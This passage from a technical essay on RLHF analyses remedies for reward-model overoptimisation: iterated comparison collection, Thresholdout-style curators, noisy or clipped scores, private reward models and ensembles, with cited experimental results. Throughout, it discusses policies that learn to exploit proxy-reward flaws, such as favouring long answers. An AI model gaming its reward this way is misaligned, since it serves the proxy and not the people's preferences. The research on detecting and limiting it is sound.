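The policy can be trained without access to the reward model's weights, so a developer could put a curator between the two to limit what the policy receives. Most remedies from adaptive data analysis would reduce only sampling error and would not help with responses that the comparisons don't cover. Collecting new comparisons during training has the best experimental support, and it appears to work mainly by improving coverage.

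| Remedy | Error it addresses | Tested in reward training? |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons and retraining | Sampling error and poor coverage | Yes |
| Thresholdout-style check against a withheld reward model | Sampling error | No |
| The same check against new human ratings | Sampling error and poor coverage | Only a close relative |
| Noisy or rounded scores | Sampling error | Only relatives |
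| Private reward-model training | Sampling error | Yes, but to protect privacy |
| Ensembles | Errors that the members don't share | Yes |

### Collecting new comparisons

A curator that uses fresh data for every round corresponds to a developer who repeatedly collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests this process over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better response in place of a person. A 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from these choices, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Nearly all settings had eight runs with different random seeds.

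After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still overoptimized slightly.

The experiments also compared ways of combining data from different rounds. Training the reward model on all comparisons so far worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. With the same amount of data, a mixture from all rounds did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. In the theory, only the newest comparisons count as fresh, so freshness doesn't seem to have mattered much. Yet 1,000 comparisons of a later policy's responses gave much better results than the same number from the original policy. This suggests that coverage mattered,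 because the reward model had been trained on the kind of response that an optimized policy produces.

The rounds were also too long for the fresh-data guarantee. The published settings suggest that each round made about 48,000 reward evaluations in about 190 batches. If the scores were sample means and the policy wrote all 48,000 responses beforehand, about 720 new comparisons would keep every score within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With 190 adaptive batches, the same guarantee needs new comparisons for each batch, or roughly 140,000 per round. (This calculation and the others in this section are not in the papers unless the text attributes them to one.)

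Restarting from the original policy was the safest choice, although it discards what the previous policy had learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized. Averaging old and new policy weights gave steady improvement but could not fix the worst runs.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, say that full retraining at every iteration takes too much compute. Their method updates a small part of the reward model at each training step and gives it access to the policy's internal states. It needs no new human labels, because it treats the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones. On a chatbot benchmark, it raised the win rate by 5.2–8.0% over the same training without it. The updates may help the reward model use its existing knowledge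 better, but they can't replace a fresh sample of people's preferences, because the reward model supplies its own labels.

### A Thresholdout-style check

Nobody appears to have tested Thresholdout on a reward model. A training loop based on it could work as follows:

1. The developer splits the comparisons at random, trains the proxy on one part and a second reward model on the other, and puts their scores on the same scale. The policy has no access to the second model.
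2. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the curator scores them with both models.
3. If the two mean scores differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the curator releases the proxy's scores.
4. If they differ by more, the curator releases the withheld model's scores with added noise and deducts each released score from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, training stops until the developer has collected new comparisons.

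A cheaper version would report only that the models disagree, skip the policy update, and deduct one from the budget.

Early in training, the policy's responses resemble those in the comparisons, so both models should score them reasonably well and seldom trigger the check. Later, the policy moves towards responses that the proxy overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured a proxy's accuracy under this kind of shift in three PPO runs. The proxy agreed with a gold model on 72–76% of pairs when the policy's response was one that the policy behind the training data would plausibly produce, and on 58–62% otherwise.

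Once the policy has found a flaw in the proxy, nearly every batch will contain outputs that exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows such a change in training where the reward comes from a list of written criteria, called a rubric. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A check that tolerated a gap of 35 points would probably have found no disagreements until after the peak, and then found them in most batches. A budget of ten disagreements could therefore last for hundreds of batches and then run out within about ten more. The check would be useful as an alarm, but it could not supply corrected scores for long.

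For the kernel reward model, whose scores are exact sample means, the cheaper version needs surprisingly little data. With m checks, at most B disagreements, an allowed sampling error of τ and a failure probability of β, the counting argument behind SparseValidate requires about

ln(2m^(B+1)/β) / (2τ²)

withheld comparisons. OpenAI's smaller summarizer trained on 1,953 batches. One check per batch, with ten disagreements, τ = 0.05 and β = 0.05, would take about 17,400 comparisons, or 27% of its 65,000.

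This guarantee is harder to extend to neural reward models. Dwork and colleagues point out that SparseValidate can answer any yes-or-no question about the withheld data, even one whose answer depends heavily on a single data point. Such questions would include whether a neural network trained on that data disagrees with the proxy. But in this example, the counting argument works only if the chance of a misleading answer to a fixed question is below about 1 in 10³⁷, and no known result for neural reward models gives a bound close to that.

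The withheld model would also miss errors it shares with the proxy, such as a bias towards long answers. Human ratings of the policy's current responses would catch these errors if the raters are free of the bias. These ratings are new data, so money, rather than a statistical budget, would limit the number of checks. Checking every twentieth batch of the summarizer's run would take 98 checks. To have 95% confidence that all 98 average ratings are within 0.1 of their true means, each check would need about 410 ratings, or about 40,000 in total.

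*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests something close to a check against the truth by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever it detects reward hacking during training. It reports that the true reward then recovered and kept improving. For one model with 7 billion parameters, larger penalties also reduced the rate of hacking on two sets of programming problems not used in training, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. However, detecting the hacking requires some access to the true reward, which developers lack when they train against a learned one.

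A simpler curator could help choose between saved versions of a policy. De Stefani and Upfal describe the Ladder, a method for competition leaderboards that reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. A developer could apply it to policies rated on withheld data. The Ladder's guarantee covers the order of the submissions but not the accuracy of every answer, though the order may be enough to choose the best policy.

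### Noisy or rounded scores

Adding random noise to each score would limit what the policy learns from it but also slow training. For example, a reward model's scores might span about 15 points, with a standard deviation of one point among responses to the same prompt. Noise equal to 5% of that span would then require about 55% more responses for an equally precise policy update, and noise of 10% would roughly triple the number needed.

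For the kernel model, the noise provably limits how much the final policy's average score can be inflated. With 65,000 comparisons and normally distributed sampling errors, Russo and Zou's information bound implies that one million scores with 5% noise can inflate that average by at most about 8% of the range.

Adding noise to the scores does little against a systematic flaw, because training averages the noise out. Suppose the proxy overrates long answers by one point. Even with 10% noise in the scores, 100 long and 100 short answers are enough to estimate this advantage to within about a quarter of a point. The policy will still learn to write long answers, but more slowly.

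No published experiment seems to have added noise to a reward model's scores to limit adaptive overfitting, but a few have tested related ideas. *Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly omitting part of the rubric to reduce reward hacking, so the same response can earn different rewards at different times. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies policies whose reward comes from a network that is still learning. These policies converged more slowly and reached lower accuracy than policies rewarded by a fixed, pretrained network, which the paper attributes to noisier rewards. That noise came from an untrained network, so the result shows that noise can hinder training but not whether deliberately adding it would prevent overfitting.

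Rounding slows learning less but reveals too much. If the curator reports only whether each response scored above the median, training needs about 57% more responses when scores are normally distributed. At one bit per response, a full run still far exceeds the allowance of about 460 bits. One bit per batch would keep a run of 400 batches within the allowance, but it would not identify which responses were good.

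Developers already use a related method, reward clipping, which treats every score above a limit as equal to the limit. *ODIN* (2024) explains that clipping can reduce reward hacking because it ignores the excess reward a policy might gain from hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) attributes the stability of one of its methods to a bounded reward. Clipping can help against poor coverage, since a response that scores far above the limit earns no more than one that scores at the limit. It doesn't generally limit information about the comparisons, because scores below the limit remain exact.

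### Privately trained reward models

If the reward model is private enough, policy training needs no curator, because all later scores are post-processing. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early pipeline of this kind. The pipeline splits the private data into three separate parts, for supervised training, the reward model and the policy, and uses DP-SGD at every stage.

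Wu and colleagues explain that private policy training alone was not enough because their privacy calculation for DP-SGD assumes that each gradient depends only on a small random batch. An ordinary reward model depends on all the comparisons it was trained on, so every gradient based on its scores would too. If the reward model is also trained privately, its scores can be treated as public during policy training.

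*PrivMedChat* (2026) applies a similar design to medical conversations. Its reward model is trained to score doctors' answers above those of non-experts. The prompts for policy training come from the same conversations, so that stage uses the private data again and the post-processing guarantee doesn't cover it. *PrivMedChat* therefore also trains the policy and its value function with DP-SGD, with a separate privacy budget for each.

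These projects aim to protect people's data, which usually takes much less noise than a guarantee against overfitting. The table lists e^ε − 1, which limits how far sample and population means can differ on average, and leaves out the very small δ term. Means of values between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1 or more adds no information about them.

| Experiment | What the privacy protects | ε | Limit on the average gap |
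|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* | Preference labels | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| The same | Preference labels | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Cho and Sun | Whole comparisons | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both of the above | As above | 2 | None |
| Wu and colleagues, film reviews | Reviews | 1 to 8 | None |

The film-review experiment used an existing sentiment classifier as its reward, so its ε values apply to the policy, not to a private reward model.

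A guarantee that holds with high probability is harder to achieve. Dwork and colleagues cite a theorem for (ε, δ)-privacy that limits the gap to 13ε, which is above 1 at ε = 0.1. Limiting the gap to 0.05 requires ε of about 0.004 and, with δ = 10⁻⁵, about 1.8 million comparisons.

Only the experiment with ε = 0.1 comes close to a useful guarantee. It had 38,821 training comparisons and added noise to the labels. If it flipped labels at random, the standard method, the privacy is pure (δ = 0), and the max-information formula limits the error to about 0.055 with 95% confidence. But this limit treats the prompts and responses as fixed, so it does not show whether they represent those the policy will encounter. The method would also flip 47.5% of the labels, leaving about as much information for estimating an average preference as 100 clean labels. The paper's evaluation score fell from 0.607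 at ε = 2 to 0.530 at ε = 0.1.

### Ensembles as a contrast

An ensemble reduces exploitable errors without limiting the information the policy receives. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, five reward models learned from the same comparisons with different random seeds. The policy received either their lowest score or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, neither rule led to overoptimization, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. In PPO, both rules also needed a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

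Taking the lowest score helps when at least one of the five models scores a response correctly. But all five were fitted to the same sample, so they can share errors from chance features of that sample as well as from the labellers' biases. Each response also receives five scores instead of one, and the method does not limit what those scores reveal about the comparisons.

The iterated experiments combined reward models from different rounds, which were trained on different comparisons. With small reward models, averaging their scores did not clearly beat using the newest model alone. With larger models of 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from a single model trained on all the comparisons.
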